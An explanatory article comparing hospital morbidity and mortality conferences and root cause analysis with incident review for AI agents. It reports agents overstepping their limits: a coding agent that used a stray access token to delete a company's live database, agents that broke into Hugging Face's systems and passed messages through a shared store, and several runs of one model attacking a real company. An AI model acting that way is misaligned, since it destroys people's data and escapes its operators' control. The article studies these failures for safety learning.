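# Case review of AI agent failures: what medicine's experience with morbidity and mortality review, root cause analysis and just culture supports

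## What a case review is and why it is proposed for AI agents

A case review is a structured examination of one failure, held to learn from it rather than to judge who is liable. Hospitals hold such reviews at regular morbidity and mortality conferences, where clinicians discuss deaths and complications among their own patients. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023) traces this practice to surgeons and anaesthetists of the early 20th century. Hospitals also carry out root cause analyses, which are formal investigations that work back from an event to the conditions behind it and recommend changes. Researchers now propose that AI developers use much the same approach to examine the failures of AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools such as a browser or a command line.

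### Two failures

*The Wrong Patient* (Chassin and Becher, 2002) describes the case of a 67-year-old woman, whom it calls Joan Morris, who came to a teaching hospital for an examination of the blood vessels in her brain. On the morning she was due to go home, the hospital's heart laboratory was expecting Jane Morrison, 77, for a procedure in which doctors thread a catheter into the heart and stimulate it electrically. At 6:15 a laboratory nurse telephoned Morrison's ward, asked for "patient Morrison" and was wrongly told she had moved to the cancer ward, where Morris was staying. Morris said she knew of no such procedure and did not want it. Her nurse took her down anyway and told her she could refuse once she got there. The heart specialist spoke to her by telephone without realising she was not the woman he had met the night before, and a junior colleague had her sign a consent form. A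 neurosurgery resident came to ask why his patient was there, then left, assuming his superior had ordered the procedure. A charge nurse noticed that Morris's name was not on the morning's list but did not press the point. About an hour into the procedure, a radiologist who had found Morris's bed empty telephoned, which exposed the mistake. The doctors stopped, and Morris went home the next day in stable condition.

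Chassin and Becher count at least 17 separate errors, none of which could have caused the event alone. They find long-standing weaknesses behind the errors. The hospital had no standard protocol for checking identity, and the laboratory's computer did not exchange data with the main system. Staff had also grown so used to incomplete information that each of them assumed the warning signs were just another example of it.

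On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, erased the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software in which mistakes should not reach customers, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token, a string of characters that works as a key, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the block of storage that held the live data at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. Some rental firms then could not find the records of people who had arrived to collect their cars.

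*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, describes the conditions behind the incident. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account because the steps for creating a token did not make the narrower options obvious. Anyone deleting the same storage through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a command sent directly to Railway's programming interface took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to those commands.

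The nurse who took the wrong patient downstairs and the agent that guessed are the obvious ones to blame. Both cases also lacked a safeguard that would have stopped the harm whoever was at fault. The hospital case unfolded more slowly, over three hours in which half a dozen people could have stepped in. The writers' positions also differed. Chassin and Becher wrote about a hospital that was not their own, while Crane had already contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab was writing for the company whose delete function was in question.

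### The terms

An incident is an event in which a system or a person's action caused or could have caused harm. An adverse event is harm to a patient caused by care rather than by the illness, and it need not involve a mistake. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from a US health agency, gives the example of a patient who has a stroke during a heart examination that doctors had good reason to order and performed correctly. The glossary of the World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) uses the term more narrowly, for preventable harm only.

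A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. In PSNet's example, a nurse gives one patient's pills to the other patient in the room, who notices the mistake and hands them back. A more confused patient would have swallowed them. Near misses differ from adverse events only in their outcome, so reviewers value them as a way to find the same weaknesses without anyone being harmed. Usage of this term also varies. WHO counts only incidents that never reached the patient, so a wrong pill swallowed without ill effect would not qualify.

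*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines incidents differently, reserving "incident" for events that cause harm and using "hazard" for those that could plausibly lead to it. Under these definitions, most of what a hospital would call a near miss is a hazard.

The main evidence in an agent case is the transcript of the agent's run, which records its instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and the results of those calls. The transcript is distinct from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

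The reasoning that a model writes out in a transcript before it acts is called its chain of thought, and it may not be a full or faithful account of why the model acts. The statement that made headlines in the PocketOS story was instead written after the deletion, when Crane asked the agent what had happened. Its reply included the line "I guessed instead of verifying." Live Science points out that models produce such text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An apology written to the person who lost the database is therefore poor evidence of what led to the deletion.

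### What a case review is not

A court works on some of the same facts as a case review, but its work can end once it decides whether a particular party broke a duty and what that party owes. The reviewers of the Morris case had to do more than identify the nurse who had ignored a patient's objections, because they also wanted to know why ignoring them had seemed normal.

An audit checks many cases against a fixed standard. It can measure what share of a hospital's charts contain a signed consent form, and Morris's chart would have passed because it contained one by the time the procedure began. A reviewer would have to read the case itself to discover that the form was worthless.

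Benchmarks test AI models roughly as exams test students. Each benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, and software called a grader scores the results. A benchmark may show that an agent fails on one task in ten, but it doesn't show why any particular failure happened, and it covers only situations its designers thought of.

Incident databases collect short entries on many events so that people can count and sort them. One such entry is the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). According to its AI-written summary, the agent deleted all the backups and caused significant data loss. But Abdelwahab reports that the backups had only become invisible in Railway's interface and that the customer got everything back. Nobody investigates before an entry like this is published, and its public sources seldom include the material an investigator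 would need. Ezell and colleagues note that reporting to AI databases is voluntary, so entries usually lack sensitive records such as the agent's chain of thought.

Emergency response comes before case review and has a different aim, which is to stop the harm. In the hospital, it meant ending the procedure. When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it stopped test runs and quarantined the model mainly responsible. OpenAI published its explanation of the causes, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), five weeks later.

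### The argument for carrying the practice over

The argument for copying hospitals' method of learning from failure has five premises. Most of them appear in the foreword that Liam Donaldson, WHO's envoy for patient safety, wrote for its 2020 guidance. The argument doesn't assume that hospitals are well run, and Donaldson presents the working system as an ideal.

1. Single failures contain information that would prevent others. Morris and Morrison may never be confused again, but a hospital without an identity check will go on exposing other patients until it adds one. Robert Wachter, who edited the series in which the Morris case appeared, spoke of the "untapped power and drama of the individual case presentation" in UCSF's *New journal series will educate physicians about medical errors* (2002). The lesson can also travel. In the online series WebM&M, experts comment each month on errors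 that readers submit anonymously, so that one hospital's failure can instruct the staff of another.

2. Those who know of failures keep quiet when they expect blame. Donaldson argues that if a hospital uses a death to track down and punish a nurse or doctor, the others become too frightened to admit mistakes, and the source of the risk stays where it was.

3. Protection from blame makes them speak. This does not follow from the second premise, because people may also keep quiet out of haste, or because they expect nothing to come of a report. WHO's own version carries two further conditions: staff must have a part in the follow-up, and they must be able to see risks to patients falling. Nor does protection have to cover everything. The usual policy, known as just culture, shelters honest error and leaves reckless conduct open to discipline.

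4. Structured review finds causes that can be acted on. The last five words carry much of the weight. Chassin and Becher separate "latent conditions", which a hospital can remedy, from "environmental factors", which it cannot change soon. The missing identity protocol belongs to the former. The pressure to keep hospital stays short, which leaves patients among staff who barely know them, belongs to the latter. A review that ended with short stays would be accurate and of little use to the hospital.

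5. The resulting changes reduce harm. For this to hold, someone has to carry out the recommendation, and the change has to work. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, protects only customers who notice within 48 hours that something has gone.

All five claims are about hospitals. Applying them to AI agents assumes that agent failures are similar enough to clinical failures for the same claims to hold.

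Ezell and colleagues make the fullest case for that likeness. They propose to treat an agent incident as medicine and aviation treat their own incidents, as the end of a chain of causes that runs from the organisation down to the individual slip. Their scheme has three kinds of cause. System factors lie in how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors lie in the task, the tools and the information it had to work with. Cognitive errors are failures of the agent to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. In the PocketOS incident, the over-broad token would be a contextual factor, and the confusion of live data with test data would be a cognitive error. Anything in training that inclined the model to guess would be a system factor. Separating the causes is useful because different parties can act on them. PocketOS could have used a narrower token, and Railway could make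 narrower tokens easier to choose, but changing the model's training is up to Anthropic.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, proposes turning much of the argument into law. Kara wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. He proposes trials of safe harbour, a legal rule that limits penalties for those who report promptly and candidly. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data and identify more reliably which agent did what. Developers would also have to plan fixes, and someone would check that the fixes were made and that other companies heard about the lessons. Someone who doubts that protection from blame increases reporting would have little reason to support safe harbour, but could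 still support independent investigations.

The premises can fail separately, and the effect on the argument depends on which one fails. Fear of blame matters only to the extent that reviewers rely on people to report failures. If developers could find every failure by searching their records, the argument would not need the claims that staff keep quiet and that protecting them makes them talk. But if the changes do not reduce harm, the earlier steps produce knowledge without improving safety.

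### How agents differ from clinicians

The bridging premise asks for enough likeness, and some differences are plain at once. None of them counts simply for or against the argument.

Investigators can test the causes of an AI agent's failure by resampling, which means restarting the model from a chosen point in the transcript and editing the evidence in front of it. Anthropic did this in a September 2026 assessment of security incidents. Medicine lacks such a test, because nobody can send the Morris staff back to 6:15 and have the nurse give a full name. Even so, a model may take a different course on a second run when nothing has changed, and a replay inside a simulation may not match behaviour in the world.

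Agents also leave a record as they work. The hospital never identified the person who answered the first telephone call, whereas a transcript holds each command in order, and software can search millions of transcripts. That could make reviews quicker and less dependent on memory or goodwill. The record could also mislead reviewers, because a chain of thought looks like an account of the agent's reasons but may leave out what mattered. The developer or the customer usually holds the record, and either may have reasons not to share it.

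An agent has no career, licence or reputation to lose, so it has no obvious equivalent of the fear that keeps a nurse silent. If the agent is the counterpart of the clinician, the second and third premises may not apply. But engineers have managers, and companies have customers, regulators and opponents in court. If the people around the agent decide whether a failure comes to light, fear of blame may affect them much as it affects hospital staff, or more strongly, given the sums involved.

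Finally, an agent exists in many copies. A correction to a model can reach every copy, whereas a nurse who learns from a mistake improves only their own work. Until the correction is made, the copies also share the flaw. In one of the incidents Anthropic assessed, four separate runs of the same model attacked the same real company. Copies can also affect one another while they run, as OpenAI's agents did when they passed messages through a shared software store. A review that covers only one agent's run could miss this.

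## The morbidity and mortality conference

### From Codman to a training requirement

Ernest Amory Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in the early 20th century, wanted hospitals to find out what became of their patients. Under his "end result system", as the hospital's magazine Proto (2015) describes it, the surgeon would fill in a card after each operation with the diagnosis and an account of how the surgery went, then add the patient's state of health a year later. Where treatment had failed, the hospital would ask why, "with a view to preventing similar failures in the future", as the Society of Hospital Medicine quotes Codman.

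Codman put the system into practice at a 12-bed private hospital he opened in 1911. *The evolution of the surgery morbidity and mortality conference* (Russell, 2025) reports that the hospital treated 337 patients in a little over five years and that Codman published their outcomes in 1918, including 123 adverse ones. He sorted errors into lack of skill or knowledge, poor judgement, lack of care or equipment, and faulty diagnosis. He attributed some bad outcomes to the disease or to patients who refused treatment, and others to "the calamities of surgery", over which no surgeon had control. According to Hektoen International (2024), he counted missing equipment as the institution's fault and wrote freely about his own mistakes.

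Unlike modern advocates of case review, however, he saw blame as useful. He thought that public exposure would shame poor surgeons and so force hospitals to change. In January 1915, at a meeting on hospital efficiency that the Boston press covered, he unveiled a cartoon of the city's doctors growing rich on the golden eggs of a goose with its head in the sand. The audience booed and many walked out. The local medical society soon asked him to step down as chair of its surgical section. He had also been the first chair of the American College of Surgeons' committee on hospital standards, but the standards it published in 1917, after he had left, did not require hospitals to analyze outcomes or identify avoidable errors.

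Russell credits the first modern conference to a committee on anaesthetic deaths that the Philadelphia County Medical Society set up in 1935 under Henry Ruth. Anaesthetists voluntarily presented their own cases, mostly deaths soon after an operation. Surgeons could attend and comment, though nobody expected them to. Codman had acted as sole judge, mostly of his own patients, and had addressed the public, whereas the Philadelphia anaesthetists spoke to colleagues. Some of them still feared that the audience would think badly of them. The committee nevertheless lasted more than a decade, and Ruth, Haugen and Grove (1947) reported on its work in *Anesthesia Study Commission; findings of 11 years' activity*. The contrast is consistent with the idea that people discuss failures more readily when they feel protected, but it rests on only two cases, and Codman's manner might have made a gentler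 scheme fail too.

By 1983, the body that accredits US specialist training required the conference in every residency, the years of hospital training that follow medical school. Surgical programmes must hold it weekly, while most medical specialties have no set frequency (Xiong, Johnson and colleagues, 2016, *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*).

### One case, step by step

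VQR's *Morbidity and Mortality*, an essay by the surgeon Pauline Chen, follows a case from her second year of residency. Surgeons had removed the cancerous oesophagus of a 65-year-old man she calls Dutch Smulder. The usual intensive care unit was under renovation, so he lay in the corner room of a temporary one, sedated, with a breathing tube in his throat and his wrists in soft restraints. During the night he worked one arm free and pulled out the tube unseen. Chen cut an opening in his neck to get air into his lungs, but his heart never restarted.

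**Choosing the case.** In surgery, a death usually puts a case on the agenda automatically. The senior resident's first thought on seeing Smulder was that they would have to present him. Selection is often less systematic. *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds* (Churchill, Murphy and Smith, 2020), a review of 21 articles, describes a traditional model in which one doctor picked the cases without any criteria.

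Even weekly surgical conferences miss many complications and deaths. MDedge, a medical news service, reports a comparison by Matthew Hutter and colleagues in which a nurse reviewed 1,439 operations and found complications in 29% of them and 28 deaths. That year's conferences had covered complications in 6% of cases, and 14 of the deaths. Choosing cases by outcome also misses errors that happen to do no harm. A surgeon who forgets to prescribe drugs against blood clots escapes review until a patient has a clot. De Vos and colleagues' department in Leiden avoids this by reviewing every patient discharged in the past week, including those who did well.

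**Choosing the presenter.** The senior resident told Chen, the trainee who had been at the bedside, to present, and she stood on the stage alone. People who took part in a case know most about it, as de Vos and colleagues point out, but they may also feel shame, and a trainee depends on the senior doctors in the audience. Someone else can present instead, with those involved helping to prepare and speaking from their seats. A presenter who was involved may leave out relevant information, as Chen did. She had dreamt that she loosened the restraint herself that night, so vividly that she could no longer tell whether it was true. She told the audience that the patient had removed his own tube and did not mention her doubt.

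Chen went through, in order, the patient's history, the operation, the loss of the tube at 2:40, the 45 minutes of resuscitation and the time of death. Surgeons customarily present these facts in a flat, impersonal voice. In *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, François, Prate and colleagues (2016) observed one meeting of each of 59 conferences in three French university hospitals. In 54 of them, the presenter also told the facts chronologically. About half used a standard format with slides.

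**Discussion.** The interim chief of surgery first tested Chen on the standard treatment for her patient's cancer, and the audience then asked about every detail of the patient's last day. De Vos and colleagues recommend an active moderator who draws in reluctant speakers and keeps the discussion from settling on one person's performance. The department chief identified the cause through his own inquiries, not the questioning. He had already spoken to the nurses and doctors and inspected the corner room, and he announced that no one could have properly watched a sedated patient there. Causes are often found outside the discussion because an hour's meeting leaves little time to investigate. François and colleagues cite an estimate that preparing one case with the more formal methods of root cause analysis takes 35 hours.

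Participants then decide whether the outcome was avoidable and, if so, what kind of error led to it. When Chen presented, the audience murmured agreement with the chief, and she felt "officially absolved of guilt". De Vos and colleagues would rather participants discuss how care is organised than argue about preventability, which is easy to see in hindsight.

Not every surgeon welcomes that shift. Russell (2013), in *Improving surgery*, asks whether it has gone too far. He cites a study of more than 9,000 operations that classed 63.5% of the errors behind complications as faults of technique and only 2% as faults of the system. He also cites research in which residents who blamed the system for an adverse event were less likely to report changing their own practice. Such percentages depend heavily on how people analyse errors, though. De Vos and colleagues describe a children's surgery department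 that attributed nearly all its errors to individuals until it adopted a structured analysis. The share it attributed to individuals then fell to 79%, probably because the method had changed rather than the surgeons' skill or the department's systems.

A usable recommendation states who will do what by when, and a later meeting checks that they did it. Chen's account of her conference includes no such recommendation or follow-up. Another surgeon told the audience that she too had had a poorly monitored patient in that corner room, which would have been a warning to the hospital if it happened before Smulder's death.

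Weak follow-up is the most persistent complaint in the literature. De Vos and colleagues borrow the phrase "rinse and repeat" to describe how doctors discuss a case, note the lessons and move on to the next. Participants went back over earlier decisions at each meeting in only eight of the 59 French conferences. *An innovative resident-driven mortality case review curriculum* cites a survey of US internal medicine programmes in which only half had any process for following up the errors their conferences identified.

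### What surgeons forgave

In the early 1970s Charles Bosk, then a graduate student in sociology, spent 18 months with the surgeons of an elite American teaching hospital. He went on their rounds, watched them operate and attended their conferences. His book, *Forgive and Remember*, explains how the surgeons could talk so openly about deaths they were responsible for.

Bosk divided errors into four kinds, which the Association for Academic Surgery lists as technical, judgemental, normative and quasi-normative. A technical error is a failure of skill, such as a badly placed stitch, and a judgemental error is a wrong decision about treatment. Surgeons saw both as part of the job. According to *The Moment of Patient Safety*, a history of clinical error in the British health service, Bosk found that colleagues forgave such errors so long as the surgeon did not repeat them. A normative error is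 a breach of duty, and senior surgeons punished even bad timekeeping fiercely because they took it as a sign of poor character. A quasi-normative error breaks a senior surgeon's personal rule, such as a certain way of closing a wound when other surgeons would accept several. Chen twice failed to get a tube down Smulder's swollen throat, which was a technical error at worst. If she had ignored the page that called her back to him, her seniors would have treated that as a normative error.

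To be forgiven, surgeons also had to confess in front of their peers, which Bosk called wearing the hair shirt, and those who refused were shut out. So the conference enforced norms as well as teaching medicine. It taught trainees, partly through fear, which failures the profession would tolerate.

This complicates the view that protection from blame brings failures to light. Bosk's surgeons spoke up although they expected harsh questions, because silence would have had worse consequences and an honest confession usually ended the matter. Their protection was conditional, and just culture later made roughly the same arrangement into policy. It also applied only inside the meeting. *The Moment of Patient Safety* reports that British doctors, too, forgave routine errors and tended to suppress them unless they were serious or repeated. Members of a profession can discuss failures candidly among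 themselves for decades without patients or other hospitals hearing anything useful.

Bosk studied only one training programme, half a century ago. Chen, who trained later, found his description disconcertingly familiar. Russell thinks most conferences have become more civil since then, though hospitals vary.

### How often doctors discussed errors

In *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (2003), Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues measured this candour. They trained doctors as observers and sent them to conferences at four US academic hospitals between July 2000 and April 2001. The observers recorded 332 case presentations, 100 in internal medicine and 232 in surgery. For each, they noted whether the case included an adverse event, whether an error had caused it, and whether anyone called it an error.

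Surgeons discussed adverse events and errors more often than internists did. An adverse event occurred in 72% of surgical cases and 37% of internal medicine cases. When an error had caused the harm, participants discussed it as an error 77% of the time in surgery and 48% in internal medicine. They attributed 79% of errors to a particular cause in surgery and 38% in internal medicine. Leaders in both fields seldom said plainly that an error was under discussion or acknowledged an error of their own.

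Physicians had about as long to discuss each case as surgeons did, so a lack of time doesn't explain why they discussed errors less often. A medical case took 34 minutes and a surgical one 12, but audience discussion filled only 15% of the time in medicine, compared with 37% in surgery. That works out at about five minutes of discussion per case in medicine and four in surgery. Invited speakers filled 43% of the time in medicine. In four of the ten medical cases where participants discussed an error, it involved another specialty, such as radiology or surgery, compared with nine of 80 in surgery, according to UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003). Someone who attended regularly would hear roughly seven discussions of error a year in medicine and 44 in surgery.

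Pierluissi and colleagues suspect that accreditation rules explain much of the gap, since surgical departments had to present all deaths and complications every week and medical departments did not. US law stops lawyers from using conferences in either field to support malpractice claims. If the researchers are right, legal protection alone did not get errors discussed, and the duty to present every case was a large part of why surgeons discussed them more. In that case, proposals to offer AI companies a safe harbour may achieve little without a duty to report. The study can't rule out other explanations, including the fact that a surgeon's error is often easier to see. Robert Wachter, head of the medical service at one of the four hospitals, told UCSF that many conferences had changed in the three years since the observers' visits.

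### Whether it makes patients safer

Xiong and colleagues reviewed 38 articles on the conference published up to 2012. Twenty-five came from surgery, ten from medicine and three from both. Only seven tested an intervention. The rest mostly described what departments did, and they had no common way of measuring errors.

Two results in the review look impressive. Antonacci and colleagues reported that overall mortality fell by 40% over four years in a surgical service that reported its cases rigorously under fixed criteria. Kirschenbaum and colleagues reported that after an intensive care service introduced a focused conference, cardiac arrests fell from 3.1 to 0.6 per 1,000 patients and deaths fell from 34 to 24 per 1,000. These decreases are too large to attribute easily to chance.

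A bigger worry than chance is that a before-and-after study at one hospital has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the conference. Over four years a hospital may hire better staff, buy new equipment, adopt new treatments or admit healthier patients. A department that starts holding conferences after an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next anyway. Leaders who care enough to start a conference also tend to change other things at the same time. Kirschenbaum's hospital, for example, introduced an audit of patients alongside the meetings. Hospitals where deaths rose may also be less keen to publish. An AI developer that adopted such meetings would have the same difficulty measuring their effect, since each new model changes the rate of failures by itself.

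Counting only the kinds of failure that a conference dealt with would avoid some of this, but such events are rare. Chen's hospital might have gone years without another patient pulling out a breathing tube unseen, whether or not it closed the corner room. François and colleagues note that some studies found no improvement in patients' outcomes, and think the likely reason is that these events are rare.

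Random assignment would deal with most of these problems. *Implementation of an in situ simulation-based training adapted from Morbidity and Mortality conference cases*, a published trial plan, would assign 15 hospital wards to three groups, all of which would hold the usual conference. One group would do nothing more, another would also receive the conference's findings by email or on paper, and the third would also rehearse the cases in simulations on the ward. Reviewers would then search patients' records for signs of adverse events. This much stronger design could show whether spreading the lessons helps, but not whether the conference itself does, because every group holds one.

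Other researchers have looked at whether the meetings lead to action. Churchill and colleagues describe an Ottawa hospital where a structured model, with set rules for choosing and analysing cases, led to 45 policy changes, compared with none before. But they found no numerical evidence that this newer style of conference benefits patients. Dermody, Thorne and Morrison (2025), in *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference*, tested a standard template at one US hospital by scoring the presentations, which is an even less direct measure of benefit to patients than counting policy changes.

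François and colleagues went further than most by following the decisions of their 59 conferences for a year. They found 282 improvement initiatives, which came from 42 departments. Staff had carried out 76% of these at least in part, which is better than the complaints about follow-up would suggest. But only 53% had a named person in charge, and 34% had a deadline. In most cases the hospitals did not know whether the change had worked, because someone had checked the effect of only 26% of the initiatives, and of only 12% formally, with an audit or a measured indicator.

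### Which features help, and what gets in the way

To compare conferences, François and colleagues gave each initiative up to six points: one for having a person in charge, one for having a deadline, and up to two each for completion and evaluation. They added up each department's points to get its effectiveness index, then looked for features that were more common among conferences in the upper half.

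In 2010, France made the conference mandatory for high-risk specialties such as surgery and intensive care. *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences to quality and safety improvement* (Lecoanet, Vidal-Trecan and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of participants at the same three hospitals. Of the 1,134 professionals involved in 54 conferences, 698 answered. About 63% of respondents fully agreed that their conference improved patient safety, although residents were less convinced than senior doctors.

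| Feature | Survey by Lecoanet and colleagues: full agreement that safety improved, without and with the feature | Study by François and colleagues: how common the feature was in the lower and upper half of the index | Did the link survive statistical adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough analysis of causes | 61% and 72% | 25% and 58% | Only in the survey |
| Standard presentation with slides | 58% and 69% | 29% and 81% | Only in the index study |
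| Written charter | 54% and 66% | 82% and 97% | In neither |
| Written record of decisions | Not tested | 57% and 94% | Yes |
| Review of earlier decisions | Not tested | 4% and 23% | No |

Judging by participants' views, thorough analysis has the strongest support. Their odds of full agreement more than doubled where it took place, though the estimate is imprecise. The standard presentation has the strongest support if the aim is to get things done. The result for written records needs some caution because the researchers found initiatives largely by reading departments' documents, so a conference that wrote its decisions down was bound to look more productive than one that acted without notes. A charter, a written statement of how the conference works, may simply be a sign of a well-organised department. So few conferences reviewed earlier decisions that the case for doing so rests more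 on common sense than on these figures.

Participants in the survey were also less likely to fully agree that the meeting avoided blame when they had looked for failures. The share who fully agreed was 49% where they did not look for failures, 34% where they looked without analysing them in depth, and 37% where the analysis was thorough. Lecoanet and colleagues suggest that deeper analysis removes the problem, but the small difference between 34% and 37% gives that little support. Although the group that didn't look for failures had only about 57 people, the simplest reading is that examining failures feels like blame to some of those present, however well it is done.

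Participants raised other complaints in the survey's free comments. Twelve mentioned lack of time, and eight described conflict, blame or subjects that nobody could raise, while four described an open atmosphere. Churchill and colleagues warn that the newer style of conference adds work that would fall mostly on residents. Including nurses and other specialties gives a fuller picture of a case, but de Vos and colleagues note that outsiders can make a team less open. Friendship within the team can also make it less open, when colleagues hold back criticism to avoid giving offence.

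AHRQ PSNet's *Perspectives on perioperative team-based morbidity and mortality conferences* (2023) summarises a survey of 1,466 people who work in and around operating theatres. They liked both the traditional conference and versions that include the whole team, but said the barriers to whole-team conferences included unsupportive leadership and fear of professional consequences. The surgery department that Russell led in New Mexico tried to ease that fear by keeping discipline out of the conference. Senior staff discussed any possible punishment separately and in confidence. The presenter would still know, however, that an honest answer at the conference could prompt that discussion.

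## Root cause analysis and its critics

Hospitals mostly reserve root cause analysis for their worst incidents. Each analysis takes a team weeks, compared with minutes for a case at a morbidity and mortality conference.

### From industry to hospitals

Engineers developed root cause analysis to find hidden faults in production processes. The petrochemical, nuclear and aviation industries then adapted it to accidents, according to *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis*. Medicine had relied more on counting incidents. Wald and Shojania, in *Root Cause Analysis*, give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has collected data on major transfusion errors since the mid-1970s so that reviewers can identify the most common types. Counting suits complications that happen fairly often, but it is little use for a disaster that a hospital may see once in a decade.

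Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost (2008), in *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Root Cause Analysis in Medicine*, credit James Bagian at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and Croteau at the Joint Commission with bringing the method into medicine in the mid-1990s. The VA runs hospitals for military veterans. The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals and came to require an analysis after every "sentinel event", its term for the gravest incidents. By 2008 VA staff had completed more than 7,000 analyses, and the Joint Commission had received nearly 4,100. Experts estimated that each took 20 to 90 hours of staff time.

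With root cause analysis, reviewers at the VA blamed individuals less than before and pointed more often to communication, policies and procedures. But the study that compared the two approaches did not measure whether the changes made after these reviews had protected anyone.

### A four-day infusion in four hours

On July 31, 2006, a 43-year-old woman with cancer of the upper throat came to a clinic in Alberta for chemotherapy. Her treatment included 5,250 mg of fluorouracil, which a portable pump was supposed to deliver over four days. The pump delivered it in four hours, and she died on August 22. The provincial cancer board asked the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada, a non-profit organisation, to investigate. The institute's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) describes the whole investigation.

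The investigators were three pharmacists, a cancer nurse and a doctor who was also a human factors engineer (someone who designs equipment and tasks around what people can reliably do). They interviewed staff, inspected the clinic and watched people at work. Two of the cancer board's staff joined the team but did not take part in the interviews with those directly involved.

The doctor's order, written the Friday before, contained the total dose and the number of days, but no pump rate. At about 2:30 on Monday afternoon a nurse sat down to work out the rate. The nurse was new to the unit and had never given a four-day fluorouracil infusion. The correct calculation was:

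5,250 mg ÷ 4 days ÷ 24 hours ÷ 45.57 mg per mL = 1.2 mL per hour

The nurse left out the division by 24 and got 28.8. The pharmacy's label also showed 28.8, since it listed the amount per 24 hours first, followed by the hourly rate in brackets. A second nurse, on the way to another task, couldn't find a calculator, did the calculation mentally and on paper, and confirmed the setting. That evening the patient heard the pump beeping and found the bag empty. The doctor on call said there was no antidote.

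The team asked what had caused the death, then what had caused each of those causes. Their analysis had three branches. The first was the overdose. The second was the treatment protocol, which put four days' supply in a single bag and added a large dose of another toxic drug on the same day. The third was the lack of any established treatment for such an overdose.

The overdose branch split into seven more. On one, the nurse trusted 28.8 because it matched the label. The label carried the 24-hour figure because of how the pharmacy interpreted legal requirements and professional guidelines. Nobody had noticed that the layout was poor for the purpose, because pharmacy staff did not know how nurses programmed the pump and the hospital had no process for reviewing its labels. On another branch, the pump had no safeguard against an excessive rate and did not display how long the infusion would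 last.

The team then tested part of this explanation. At a different clinic, it asked experienced nurses to set up the same model of pump from a copy of the label. In three of five sessions, the nurse entered wrong data. One entered 28.8 mL per hour and confirmed it when an assistant playing the second nurse asked. When the tester then asked, she said that rate made sense for a bag of about 130 mL that had to last four days. Five sessions are very few, and none of these nurses had used that model before. Even so, the result makes it hard to blame the error on one careless person.

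The analysis produced 16 causal statements, ranked by priority, each linking a condition to its effect. The first was that an order without a pump rate forced nurses to rely on a complex calculation. The team listed five more findings separately because it could not establish that they had affected the outcome. One of these was that the hospital had no system for sorting incidents by the harm they might still cause. Staff had coded this incident as "moderate", and senior managers did not hear of it for 18 days.

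The team made 40 recommendations, each with a time frame and someone responsible. It classified each by whether it would eliminate, control or accept a hazard, and only three fell under "eliminate". *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident* (Dobish, Greenall and Hyland, 2007) reports that the cancer board, which had already taken the 24-hour figure off its labels, then decided to give all fluorouracil infusions with elastomeric pumps. In these pumps, a stretched balloon pushes the drug out at a fixed rate, so nobody has to enter a number.

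That is about as good a result as the method can produce, but it protected patients in only one province. The investigators had identified seven earlier deaths from similar overdoses, but information about them was so hard to find that it had helped nobody in Alberta. Fourteen years later, further reports of severe harm and death involving portable pumps prompted ISMP Canada's *Ambulatory Infusion Pumps* (2021), though the same mistake was not necessarily the cause.

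### Ranking the remedies

The same finding can lead a hospital to replace the pump or to tell nurses to be careful with it. The corrective-action hierarchy ranks such responses by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The VA based its 2001 version on a similar ranking in workplace safety, and the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) reproduces it with examples. The last column of the table below applies the hierarchy to the fluorouracil case.

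| Level | General examples | Fluorouracil case |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing that fits only the correct connector; the same model of pump throughout a hospital | Pumps with a fixed rate |
| Intermediate | Software alerts; checklists; two nurses calculating a dose independently | Clearer labels; calculations built into the order form |
| Weaker | Training; warnings; new policies; one person reviewing another's calculation | Teaching nurses to estimate how long a bag should last |

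Small differences in design can change how a remedy ranks. Two independent calculations rank above a review of one calculation, because a reviewer who has seen the first answer tends to reach the same one. ISMP Canada concluded that the second nurse's check had not been truly independent.

The ranking comes from engineering experience, and medicine has done little to test it. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) still listed it among the ideas that healthcare might evaluate. Some actions are also ranked generously. Visible involvement by a hospital's leaders counts as a stronger action, although its effect depends entirely on what the leaders do. So when researchers report that most recommendations are weak, they are predicting, without having measured harm to patients, that the changes will not last.

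### Where the questions stop

In the fluorouracil case, no single condition was enough to kill the patient. AHRQ's *Root Cause Analysis*, another PSNet primer, explains such incidents with the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through only when holes in several slices line up. The name "root cause analysis" suggests instead that an incident has one underlying cause to find. Investigators who settle on one cause may overlook how the safeguards interact, so some people would rename the method "systems analysis".

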